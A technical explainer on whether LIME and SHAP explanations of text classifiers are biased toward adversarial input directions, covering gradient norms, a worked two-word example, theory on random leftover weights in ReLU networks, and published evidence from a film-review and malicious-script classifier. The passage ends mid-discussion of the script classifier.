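# Do LIME and SHAP explanations of text classifiers favour adversarial input directions?

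## What gradients, LIME and SHAP measure on a text

LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model without needing access to its inner workings. Given a text, such as a film review that a classifier has labelled negative, both methods remove words, record how the classifier's output changes, and use those changes to give each word an importance score. Older gradient methods do use the model's inner workings. They take the derivative of the output with respect to the numbers that represent a word, and score the word by the size of that derivative.

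A known weakness of derivatives is that a neural network's output can change steeply in directions that no real text takes. A tiny step along such an adversarial direction can flip the prediction. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, reported that LIME and SHAP highlighted some of the same neutral words as the derivative-based scores. They added that, for simple cases, one can show that both methods are also biased toward adversarial directions, but they gave no proof or analysis.

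LIME and SHAP can favour adversarial input directions, but whether they do depends on how they remove words. They compare the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the text and never compute a derivative, so an adversarial direction can affect their scores only if removing a word happens to move the input along it. The account of the methods below ends with an example of this bias in a made-up classifier of two-word reviews.

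### The word gradient and its length

A neural text classifier first looks up each word in a table that assigns it a vector of numbers, called a word embedding. (Many classifiers split words into smaller pieces called tokens, but the difference rarely matters here.) A text is then a sequence of embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$. If each embedding has $p$ numbers, the network's input has $n \times p$ numbers. For example, the review classifier of Melamed and Caruana takes 500 words of 64 numbers each, or 32,000 inputs.

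Write $f(e_1, \dots, e_n)$ for the classifier's score for one class. The word gradient of word $j$ is the vector of derivatives $g_j = \partial f / \partial e_j$. It describes what happens to the score when the embedding of that word shifts by a small vector $\delta$ while everything else stays put:

$$f(\dots, e_j + \delta, \dots) \approx f(\dots, e_j, \dots) + g_j \cdot \delta.$$

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, uses this same expansion to justify treating derivatives as measures of importance.

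The word gradient has a direction and a length, and text methods usually throw the direction away. For an image one can follow the gradient: brighten some pixels a little, darken others, and look at the result, which is still an image. A word allows no such thing. The vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space, and a small step from the point for "plot" along its gradient almost always lands where there is no word at all. Melamed and Caruana give this as the reason why practitioners look at the norm of each word's gradient. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) adds a more mundane one: the individual dimensions of an embedding mean nothing to a human reader, so somebody has to pool the $p$ derivatives into one number. The usual choice is the Euclidean length, which gives the gradient-norm score

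$$\|g_j\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{p} g_{jk}^2}.$$

By the expansion above, $\|g_j\|$ is the maximum rate, over all directions, at which the score can change as the embedding of word $j$ moves. This maximum occurs in the direction of the gradient, which generally does not lead to the embedding of any word. So a word can have a large gradient norm because of a sensitivity that no word substitution would reveal.

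"The gradient method" has several versions. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of how well attribution scores reflect a text classifier's reasoning, counts six. One can differentiate either the final probability or the raw score before it, then pool the derivatives by the sum of their absolute values, their Euclidean length or their plain mean. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the mean of the absolute values and the Euclidean length. Of these pooling methods, only the plain mean lets positive and negative derivatives cancel.

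Another way to reduce a gradient to one value, besides taking its norm, is to multiply it by the embedding, $g_j \cdot e_j$. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) presents both as alternatives. The product keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the embedding, whereas the norm includes every component. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), which measures embeddings from the centre of the vocabulary before multiplying, states that the product removes the components orthogonal to the embedding and that there is no known simple way to interpret them. LIME and SHAP resemble the product more than the norm in this respect, because removing a word also moves its embedding along one line, from the word to whatever replaces it.

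### LIME on a text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They replace the classifier, in the neighbourhood of one input, by a linear function simple enough for a person to read. For a text that function depends only on which words are present. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, spell out what the standard implementation does with a text of $d$ distinct words:

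1. It draws a number $s$ uniformly at random between 1 and $d$.
2. It picks $s$ of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. A vector $z$ of ones and zeros records which words remain.
3. It runs the classifier on what is left and stores the output $y$, the probability of the class under study.
4. It gives this sample a weight that falls with the cosine distance between $z$ and the all-ones vector of the full text.
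5. After $n$ such rounds it fits a linear function of $z$ to the stored outputs, by weighted least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression). The coefficient of a word is its LIME score.

The weight in the fourth step depends only on how many words have gone. The full text corresponds to a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, the shortened text to one of length $\sqrt{d-s}$, and their inner product is $d-s$, so the cosine distance comes to $1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$. The weight is

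$$\psi(s/d) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$, the bandwidth, sets how fast the weight decays. The defaults are $n = 5{,}000$ samples and $\nu = 0.25$. (The documentation of the LIME package lists a kernel width of 25, which is the same thing, because the code multiplies the distance by 100.)

When LIME removes half of a text's distinct words, $s/d = 0.5$ and the distance from the original is $1 - 0.707 = 0.293$. Squaring this gives 0.0858, and dividing by $2\nu^2 = 0.125$ gives 0.686, so the sample's weight is $e^{-0.686}$, or about 0.50. A review missing half its vocabulary still counts half as much as the full review. Such samples are common because $s$ is uniform. The average sample lacks half of the text's distinct words before weighting, and about 30 per cent after weighting if the text is long. LIME's "local" neighbourhood is therefore much broader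 than the infinitesimal one that a gradient describes, and one cannot simply assume that LIME inherits the gradient's faults.

By default, the LIME package removes every occurrence of a word from the text. If the user specifies that word order matters, it treats each occurrence separately and replaces each one it removes with the dummy string "UNKWORDZ". In both cases, another vector takes the place of the word's embedding. It can be the embedding of the next word moving up, padding at the end of the input, or the embedding for an unknown word. This vector is called the word's replacement embedding, and the choice of it matters a good deal.

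LIME scores also vary for reasons unrelated to adversarial directions. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the method as still popular despite documented instability across repeated runs. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, but the number their theorem requires contains a factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is around $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth. This is a weakness of the bound more than of LIME, but it means that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a run of 5,000 samples. They also found that the score of one word, "came", was negative at a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose between the two. A single unexpected word highlighted by LIME is therefore weak evidence about the classifier.

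### SHAP on a text

SHAP borrows its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide what they earn together, when some of them contribute more in certain company than in other company. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply his answer with features as the team and the prediction as the earnings. Let $N$ be the set of the text's $d$ words and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the words in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

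$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty text. The scores of all the words sum to the difference between the output on the full text and the output on the empty one. Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value is the only additive score with this property and two others. The more substantial of those two, consistency, means that a word's score does not fall when a change to the model increases the word's contribution or leaves it the same.

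We still have to choose $v$, which defines the classifier's output when words are absent, because the classifier has only dealt with complete inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, call $v$ the value function and consider it often the most consequential choice of all. They distinguish three versions. The conditional version averages the output over real data that agree with the words still present. The marginal version fills the gaps with values drawn from a reference distribution, whether or not they fit the rest. The third fills them with one fixed reference value. Their example shows that changing this reference can change the scores even when the model and prediction stay the same. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, each factor gets a score of ½ against the reference $(0, 0)$, while against $(1, 0)$ the first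 factor gets 0 and the second gets 1.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional version, which would keep the comparison among realistic inputs, but approximate it by assuming that features are independent and, if necessary, that the model is linear. The SHAP library's text component simplifies further and uses the fixed-reference version. According to the library's documentation, it replaces a hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "..." if there is no mask token, and returns a single altered text without averaging. The uniqueness theorem still holds for the resulting scores, but only relative to this definition of absence, and it does not guarantee that the altered texts resemble anything in the training data.

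The exact formula requires the classifier's output on all $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call infeasible beyond about 20 features. Two estimators avoid evaluating every subset.

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a linear regression like LIME's. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) writes it as a linear fit to the outputs on inputs multiplied element by element by zeros and ones, so an absent feature is one set to zero. A sample with $k$ of the text's $d$ distinct words present has weight $(d-1) / \bigl(\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)\bigr)$, and when all subsets are included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME's weights, which Lundberg and Lee call heuristic, do not have this property. The two weightings differ most on nearly empty texts. For a text of 20 distinct words, Kernel SHAP gives a sample with a single word left the same weight, 0.05, as a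 sample with a single word missing, while LIME gives them about 0.008 and 0.995. If a classifier behaves strangely on nearly empty inputs, Kernel SHAP is more exposed to that behaviour than LIME.

Most users of the library get the Partition estimator on text, since SHAP's *Partition explainer* guide lists it as the default there. It arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups, divides the credit between the largest groups first, and then works down the branches. The results are Owen values, a relative of Shapley values in which groups enter as blocks. With a balanced tree, the number of steps in the exact computation grows with the square of the text's length instead of exponentially, according to the SHAP documentation. As a side effect, also described in the guide, the procedure often leaves credit on a whole group without dividing it among the members. A neutral word can then share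 credit for its neighbour's effect, even when no adversarial direction is involved.

### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier takes exactly two words, each with an embedding of two numbers $(a, b)$, and calls a review negative when the score

$$f = 0.2 + 0.1\,(a_1 + a_2) + 0.02\,a_1 a_2 + 3\,b_2$$

exceeds 0.5. Let "dreadful" have the embedding $(5, 0)$ and "plot" the embedding $(1, 0)$, and let every other word in the vocabulary have a zero in second place too. The last term, $3 b_2$, then vanishes on every real text. On "dreadful plot" the score is $0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9$, so the review is negative.

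The word gradient for "dreadful" is $(0.1 + 0.02 \cdot 1,\ 0) = (0.12,\ 0)$, with length 0.12. For "plot" it is $(0.1 + 0.02 \cdot 5,\ 3) = (0.2,\ 3)$, with length 3.01. The gradient norm ranks "plot" far ahead entirely because of the second coordinate, which no word uses. This coordinate is adversarial because lowering $b_2$ by only 0.15 reduces the score to 0.45 and flips the prediction, whereas $a_1$ would have to drop by more than 3 to do the same.

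Removing a word replaces its embedding with $(0, 0)$. The score is 0.7 for "dreadful" alone, 0.3 for "plot" alone and 0.2 with both removed. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Plot" adds $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$ when it comes first and $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$ when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. "Dreadful" adds 0.5 or 0.6, so its value is 0.55. The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, as they must. (With only two words, the Partition estimator gives the same values.) The LIME calculation here omits the ridge penalty and the unaltered text that the package includes as its first sample. Both matter on a text this short, but hardly on one with dozens of words and 5,000 samples. That leaves three distinct altered texts and three unknowns, an intercept and two coefficients, so the linear function fits exactly whatever the weights. The coefficients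 are 0.5 for "dreadful" and 0.1 for "plot". Neither method's values reflect the 3 in the gradient of "plot", because removing words never changed $b_2$.

If only the replacement embedding changes, to $(0, -0.2)$, a vector that belongs to no word, each altered text without "plot" scores 0.6 lower than before. The same arithmetic then gives the last row of the table.

| Word and replacement embedding | Gradient norm | LIME | SHAP |
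|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful", either replacement | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| "plot", replaced by (0, 0) | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "plot", replaced by (0, −0.2) | 3.01 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With the second replacement "plot" overtakes "dreadful" in both methods, although the classifier and the review are the same.

### Which highlights count as errors

Training texts often lie, exactly or nearly, in a subspace of all possible inputs, called the data subspace here. In the example, it is the set of inputs with $b_1 = b_2 = 0$. A direction is adversarial if a small change to the input along it flips the prediction. We consider adversarial directions orthogonal to the data subspace. The off-subspace component of the gradient is the part orthogonal to the data subspace, and an importance score is biased toward adversarial directions if it depends on this component. The gradient norm always depends on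 it. In the example, LIME and SHAP depend on it with one replacement embedding but not with the other.

In practice, people notice when an explanation highlights a strange word, such as a neutral word or a canonical token. A neutral word is one that readers don't associate with any of the classes, such as "getting" in a film review. A canonical token is a fixed placeholder that preprocessing puts into many texts, for instance to replace a user's name or file path. Melamed and Caruana found two of them highlighted in a malicious computer script. Such highlights look wrong, but an explanation can be judged either by its plausibility, which is how far it matches what a human would call important, or by its faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what the classifier computes. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour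 near the input.

An explanation that highlights a neutral word is implausible by definition, but it may still be faithful to the classifier. In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those are in the atheism class. This suggests that the classifier had learned to rely on the header and that LIME's explanation was faithful.

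The inflated score for "plot" in the last row of the table correctly measures how much the classifier's output falls, on average over the two orders, when $(0, -0.2)$ replaces the word. But this describes the classifier's behaviour on inputs that contain that vector, so the score is misleading if read as a description of how the classifier treats reviews made of words.

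## Why trained networks have large gradients in directions the data never use

In the two-word example, the classifier had a hand-picked coefficient of 3 on a coordinate that no word uses. Real networks can end up with such coefficients without anybody choosing them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this for a small, idealised kind of network. These coefficients are set randomly before training, and training cannot change them.

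### Weights that training never changes

The network takes an input $x$ of $d$ numbers. (For a text, $d = n \times p$. In the LIME formulas $d$ was the number of distinct words.) It computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x),$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. Each of the $m$ terms is a neuron with its own weight vector $w_i$, and a neuron is active when $w_i \cdot x$ is positive. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called ReLU. Before training, every entry of $w_i$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, a standard choice, and each output weight $u_i$ is $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random. Gradient descent then adjusts the $w_i$ to reduce the logistic loss, while the $u_i$ stay fixed.

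Every training input lies exactly in the data subspace, $P$, which has dimension $d - \ell$, so there are $\ell$ independent directions orthogonal to it. Melamed and colleagues make no other assumptions about the data, such as how many points there are or how far apart they lie.

For a training input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to one weight vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = L'(y f(x)) \cdot y\, u_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot x > 0] \cdot x.$$

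Everything in front of the last $x$ is a single number, so each training step adds a linear combination of training inputs to $w_i$. These inputs all lie in $P$, so the part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $P$, written $\hat{w}_i$, keeps its random initial value throughout training. The argument does not depend on classification, and *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) notes the same fact for ReLU networks trained on regression.

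At an input $x_0$ in $P$, the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons, so its off-subspace component is the sum of $u_i \hat{w}_i$ over the same neurons. Which neurons are active does not depend on the $\hat{w}_i$, because $x_0$ has no component for them to multiply. With $k$ active neurons, the off-subspace component is therefore a sum of $k$ independent random vectors. Each of its $\ell$ coordinates has variance $k/(md)$, and its squared length is about $k\ell/(md)$. The theorem gives up a factor of two in exchange for near certainty. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the initial weights,

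$$\left\| \Pi_{P^\perp} \nabla f(x_0) \right\| \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ keeps only the part orthogonal to $P$. The bound depends on the fraction $k/m$ of neurons that are active and the fraction $\ell/d$ of directions that the data leave unused.

The review classifier of Melamed and Caruana has $d = 32{,}000$ input dimensions. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, and 6,000 directions accounted for practically all the variance. That leaves $\ell = 26{,}000$ directions. If half the neurons are active, the lower bound on the gradient's length in those directions is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8125 / 2} \approx 0.45$. The typical length is about 0.64, and a matching upper bound in the same paper is 0.90.

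Melamed and Caruana judge whether 0.45 is large by comparing it with the slope between real inputs. If two inputs are about $\sqrt{d}$ apart and the output changes by a fixed amount between them, the average slope is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.006 here. This comparison probably overstates the contrast, because 0.006 is an average along one path, and the on-subspace part of the gradient at a single point can be much larger. Before training, that part is random too, with a length of about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 6{,}000/32{,}000} \approx 0.31$, and the theorem does not imply that training shrinks it.

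### From a steep slope to a flipped prediction

Neurons switch on and off as the input moves, so a steep slope at $x_0$ does not guarantee an adversarial example nearby. Melamed and colleagues therefore also prove a theorem about a specific change $z$ to the input. They construct $z$ by adding up the $\hat{w}_i$ of all neurons whose output weight opposes the current prediction, subtracting the $\hat{w}_i$ of all those whose output weight supports it, and scaling the result.

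Moving along $z$ raises the input to every opposing neuron and never raises the input to a supporting one. The reason is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Each $\hat{w}_i$ has a squared length of about $\ell/d$, while its product with the sum of all the others is only about $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$, so a neuron's own contribution to $z$ wins if $\ell$ is well above $m$. The exact condition is $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$. Under it, with probability at least $1 - 5(m e^{-\ell/16} + d^{-1/2})$, adding $z$ flips the sign of $f(x_0)$, and

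$$\|z\| \ \le\ 8\sqrt{2}\ |f(x_0)| \cdot \frac{m}{k'} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ counts the active neurons that oppose the prediction. Apart from its sign, the direction of $z$ is the same for every input in $P$, and only the size depends on $x_0$. It is not the direction of the gradient, which sums over active neurons only. The proof would fail along the gradient, since inactive neurons might not stay inactive.

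With $d = 32{,}000$ and $\ell = 26{,}000$, the condition allows at most 46 hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique, and their own demonstrations fall far outside it, using between 100 and 4,000 neurons on inputs of two or three numbers. The guaranteed bound on $\|z\|$ is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are both active and opposed, $\|z\|$ is at most about 50 times the output. For an output of 1, that bound is 28 per cent of the length of an input whose coordinates are around 1. Dividing the same output by the typical slope of 0.64 suggests that a change of 1.6 might be enough, assuming that no neuron switches on or off.

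### What a different seed changes

If the off-subspace gradient consists of leftover random weights, a second network trained on the same data from another seed will have an unrelated off-subspace gradient. Melamed and Caruana prove a version of this: when $\ell$ and the number of active neurons are fixed fractions of $d$ and $m$, the two networks' off-subspace gradients at the same input have a cosine similarity of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. This is the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors in $\ell$ dimensions, about 0.006 for $\ell = 26{,}000$.

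The theorem seems to understate how often its bound fails. It bounds the inner product of the two gradients by $\sqrt{2\ell}/d$, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially as the networks get wider. But the proof divides by $m^2$, when output weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ justify dividing only by $m$. With the corrected factor and half the neurons active, the inner product exceeds the bound for about one pair of networks in 200, whatever the width. The correction does not change the order of the cosine.

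Some evidence from images suggests that the size of the effect is stable across seeds. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports results for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five seeds each. The number of adversarial directions varied slightly between seeds, and the distance to the decision boundary varied less between seeds than between images. These results fit the explanation that the directions come from weights left over from random initialization, since the total length of those weights hardly depends on the random draw. The results would also fit every network learning the same directions from the data, because these measurements don't show whether the directions coincide across seeds.

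An explanation depends on how the off-subspace component is divided among the words. Suppose the 26,000 unused directions are spread evenly over the 500 words of a review, giving each word 52 unused directions out of 64. The off-subspace part of each word's gradient is then about 0.0285 long, varying by about 10 per cent from word to word because of the random draw alone. A word's squared gradient norm is the sum of the squared lengths of its on-subspace and off-subspace parts.

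Suppose training always gives "dreadful" an on-subspace gradient of length 0.010 and "plot" one of 0.005. The squares of these lengths differ by 0.000075. The difference between the two words' squared off-subspace lengths varies randomly with the seed, and its standard deviation is about 0.000225, three times as large. So "plot" gets the higher gradient-norm score under about 37 per cent of seeds, although "dreadful" matters twice as much along the directions that texts use. Among 500 words, the longest off-subspace part will be about 30 per cent longer than average, and which word has it depends on the seed.

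This can scramble a ranking, but it is too weak to explain everything Melamed and Caruana saw. Their histogram of word-gradient norms for a review leaves out negligible values, yet it still has many words below 0.1 on a normalised scale and others well above it. Random draws with 52 unused directions per word would not produce this wide a spread. Either the unused directions are divided very unevenly among the words, or something else about the classifier makes some word gradients much longer than others.

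The small number of directions per word also weakens the cosine result. The cosine expected by chance is around 0.006 over the whole input, but around $1/\sqrt{52} \approx 0.14$ for a single word. The single-word figure is the relevant one for Melamed and Caruana's filter, because it checks word by word whether gradients agree across several networks and keeps the words where they do.

### Smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation

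Melamed and colleagues prove that starting with smaller weights reduces the off-subspace gradient, as expected if the leftover weights cause the problem. When the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$, this gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, again with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. Reducing $\beta$ to a tenth therefore reduces the bound to a tenth. With $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt{2})$, the gradient falls below $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is the order of magnitude of the slope between real inputs.

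L2 regularisation adds the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_i \|w_i\|^2$ to the loss. Its derivative, $\lambda w_i$, has a component outside $P$, so it changes the part of the weights that training on the data alone leaves unchanged. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies $\hat{w}_i$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so $T$ steps multiply the bound on the gradient by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, the values in one of the paper's demonstrations, halving $\hat{w}_i$ takes about 6,900 steps. Light regularisation over a short training run may therefore change $\hat{w}_i$ very little.

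In that demonstration, seven points lie on a diagonal line in the plane, and a network with 100 hidden neurons learns to classify them. Unlike in the theorem, gradient descent trains both layers. With default settings, the decision boundary passes close to the points on either side of the line. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding L2 regularisation, moves the boundary much further from the points. A five-layer network behaves similarly.

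Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on MNIST images projected to 32 dimensions, and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. They reduced the initial weights of the first layer only and then attacked 200 points. With smaller initial weights, an attacker needed larger changes when moving off the data subspace or in any direction, but there was almost no difference for attacks within the subspace. These experiments support the mechanism in deeper networks, but they do not test whether real data lie in a subspace, because the data in all of them were constructed to do so.

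### Does a text classifier meet the assumptions?

Melamed and Caruana leave the architectures used for text to future work. Reasoning from the update rule above mostly suggests that their results do not apply directly to these architectures, but no proved theorem or experiment supports that reasoning here.

The biggest difference is that text networks share weights between positions, whereas in the theorem each of the 32,000 inputs has its own weight in every neuron. The review classifier is a recurrent network, which applies the same matrix to each word in turn. Attention layers also use the same matrices at every position. The updates to such a matrix are combinations of single-word embeddings, each with 64 numbers, so the matrix keeps its initial values only in directions that no word embedding uses. A vocabulary of thousands of words will normally use all 64 dimensions, so no part of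 the input matrix stays untouched. The figure of 26,000 is not relevant to this network because it counts unused directions over whole texts.

It is also unclear where the 26,000 unused directions come from. If the embeddings use all 64 dimensions and most words can occur at most positions, real texts should spread over nearly the whole input space. Padding is an obvious possible cause. If reviews typically filled about 94 positions and padding took up the rest, they would use about 6,000 dimensions (94 × 64), which would match the count. Melamed and Caruana also expect fewer unused directions once they disregard the padding. Unused directions at padded positions cannot lengthen the gradient of an actual word.

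Many classifiers also train their embeddings. Each training step moves a word's embedding along its word gradient, including any off-subspace component. The embeddings therefore drift into directions that were unused at first, and they drift most in those where the random initial weights make the network most sensitive. The data then have components in these directions, so the weights there receive updates. The seed may still influence the result, but through what the embeddings come to encode. Freezing the embeddings avoids this complication.

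There is theory for the case where data lie only roughly in a subspace. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) analyses directions in which the data vary little, rather than directions they never use. In its example, a classifier separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases. The presence of a beak varies little, but the classifier needs it for hummingbirds and very large insects. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance direction, where the loss curves sharply, and these steps are far too small for the low-variance direction. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the paper shows that learning in the low-variance direction takes longer by a factor of $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$, where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations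 in the high- and low-variance directions. If $\sigma_\parallel$ is ten times $\sigma_\perp$, learning in the low-variance direction takes a hundred times as many steps.

This predicts that longer training should help, whereas under the exact theorem no amount of training without regularisation does. Haldar and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The training loss was close to zero after about ten, yet resistance to attack kept growing. It grew faster with an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature, but did not grow in networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. They also cite earlier experiments in which reducing the dimension of the data with principal component analysis did not make the models robust, which is evidence against unused directions being the whole explanation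 of adversarial examples. For text, slow learning along embedding directions in which words differ little seems a more plausible mechanism than weights that never change, although the experiments used only images.

Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small perturbations orthogonal to a curved data manifold exist. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), an earlier paper by three members of Haldar's group, reports that the largest coordinate of such perturbations can become arbitrarily small as the number of surplus dimensions grows.

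### Adversarial directions as predictive features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) gives a quite different account. It calls a function of the input a useful feature if it correlates with the label, and a robust feature if the correlation remains after the worst small change an adversary can make. Some features are useful but not robust. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on these as readily as on robust ones, and an adversarial perturbation works by altering them.

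The main experiment in Ilyas et al.'s "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a human, every image in the resulting data set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this data and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels, where random guessing would be 10 per cent accurate. The network's accuracy was 63.3 per cent when the wrong classes were picked at random, compared with 95.3 per cent for normal training. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent when the wrong class depended on the original one, so that anything visible in the image pointed to an incorrect answer.

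Weights left over from initialization cannot explain this, because ordinary test images have no component in unused directions, and a network that had learned to use only those directions would have no information for classifying them. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images. Ilyas and colleagues give the same explanation for why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another, which is that both networks have learned the same fragile features. If the directions came only from initial weights, such transfer would be hard to explain given the cosine theorem.

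A classifier can have a large gradient in a direction where the data vary little because that direction is informative. Ilyas and colleagues study two classes with normally distributed inputs, means $\pm\mu$ and a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best classifier is then the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. Suppose one feature has mean ±1 and variance 1, and a second has mean ±0.1 and variance 0.001. The weights are 1 and 100. At the centre of the positive class the score is $1 + 10 = 11$, and lowering the second feature by slightly more than 0.11 flips the prediction. The gradient resembles the one for "plot" in the two-word example, but here the direction with the larger gradient is the better predictor on real data.

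The two accounts are compatible, since a network can have both leftover weights and fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out other causes, and they cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a reply, questions whether the fragile features are useful beyond the supervised models that reveal them. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still calls the cause of adversarial examples an open problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another possible cause. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

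*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a way to compute a small subspace directly from a trained network's parameters. Removing that subspace from adversarial perturbations cut their success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42 per cent. This narrows down where the perturbations lie but doesn't settle where they come from, because leftover weights and learned features could both produce such a concentration.

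The meaning of a high explanation score depends on why the model is sensitive to that direction. A score due to leftover weights reflects a sensitivity that no real text triggers, whereas a score due to a fragile feature, such as the header words in the newsgroup posts, is faithful to the model. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, nobody can expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to humans.

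Retraining with several seeds can help to tell these cases apart, but a word's high rank under every seed is not enough. A word with many unused directions will have a long gradient whatever the seed, so its gradients must also point in similar directions across seeds. The networks must also share the same embeddings, because if each learns its own, the coordinates mean different things and gradients that reflect the same learned feature can look unrelated.

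## The two examples behind the claim about LIME and SHAP

The published evidence that LIME and SHAP share the gradient norm's faults consists of two classifiers, with one explained text for each. Melamed and Caruana presented it in a poster at XAI in Action, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on explainable AI. Their main purpose was to propose their own explanation method, and they included the LIME and SHAP results in the appendices for comparison.

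### A negative film review

The first classifier labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a running summary from one word to the next. Melamed and Caruana took the architecture and settings from a public notebook and trained the network for 50 epochs.

Practically all the variance in the reviews lies in 6,000 directions, and 95 per cent lies in the first 4,000. Padding could explain such a low count, but so could the number of reviews in the principal component analysis, which Melamed and Caruana do not report. An analysis of $N$ texts finds at most $N-1$ directions with any variance, so a sample of about 6,000 reviews would give the same result even if reviews filled the whole input space.

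The review being explained is about 85 words long and covers a Steven Seagal film. The reviewer complains of "a poor story line, an impossible plot" and gives the film 1 out of 10. Melamed and Caruana marked the ten words that had the longest gradients and judged them neutral even in context.

LIME highlighted "gets", "getting", "plot" and "acting", among other words. Melamed and Caruana consider all four neutral and say LIME was wrong to mark "plot" and "acting" as negative. They describe "gets" and "getting" as "both colored as opposite sentiment related", which could mean that the two words had opposite colours or that both had the colour of the positive class. They report that SHAP picked mostly neutral words. The only overlap they report with the gradient norm is that both methods picked "a few" of the words with long gradients.

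### A malicious script

Network administrators use PowerShell, a scripting language, to run tasks on many machines at once, and attackers use it to write malware. Melamed and Caruana trained a neural network to tell malicious scripts from harmless ones. They wanted explanations that would show security analysts which part of a script is harmful. Before training, they replaced private user information with standard tokens. They do not describe the network's architecture or say how many scripts they used.

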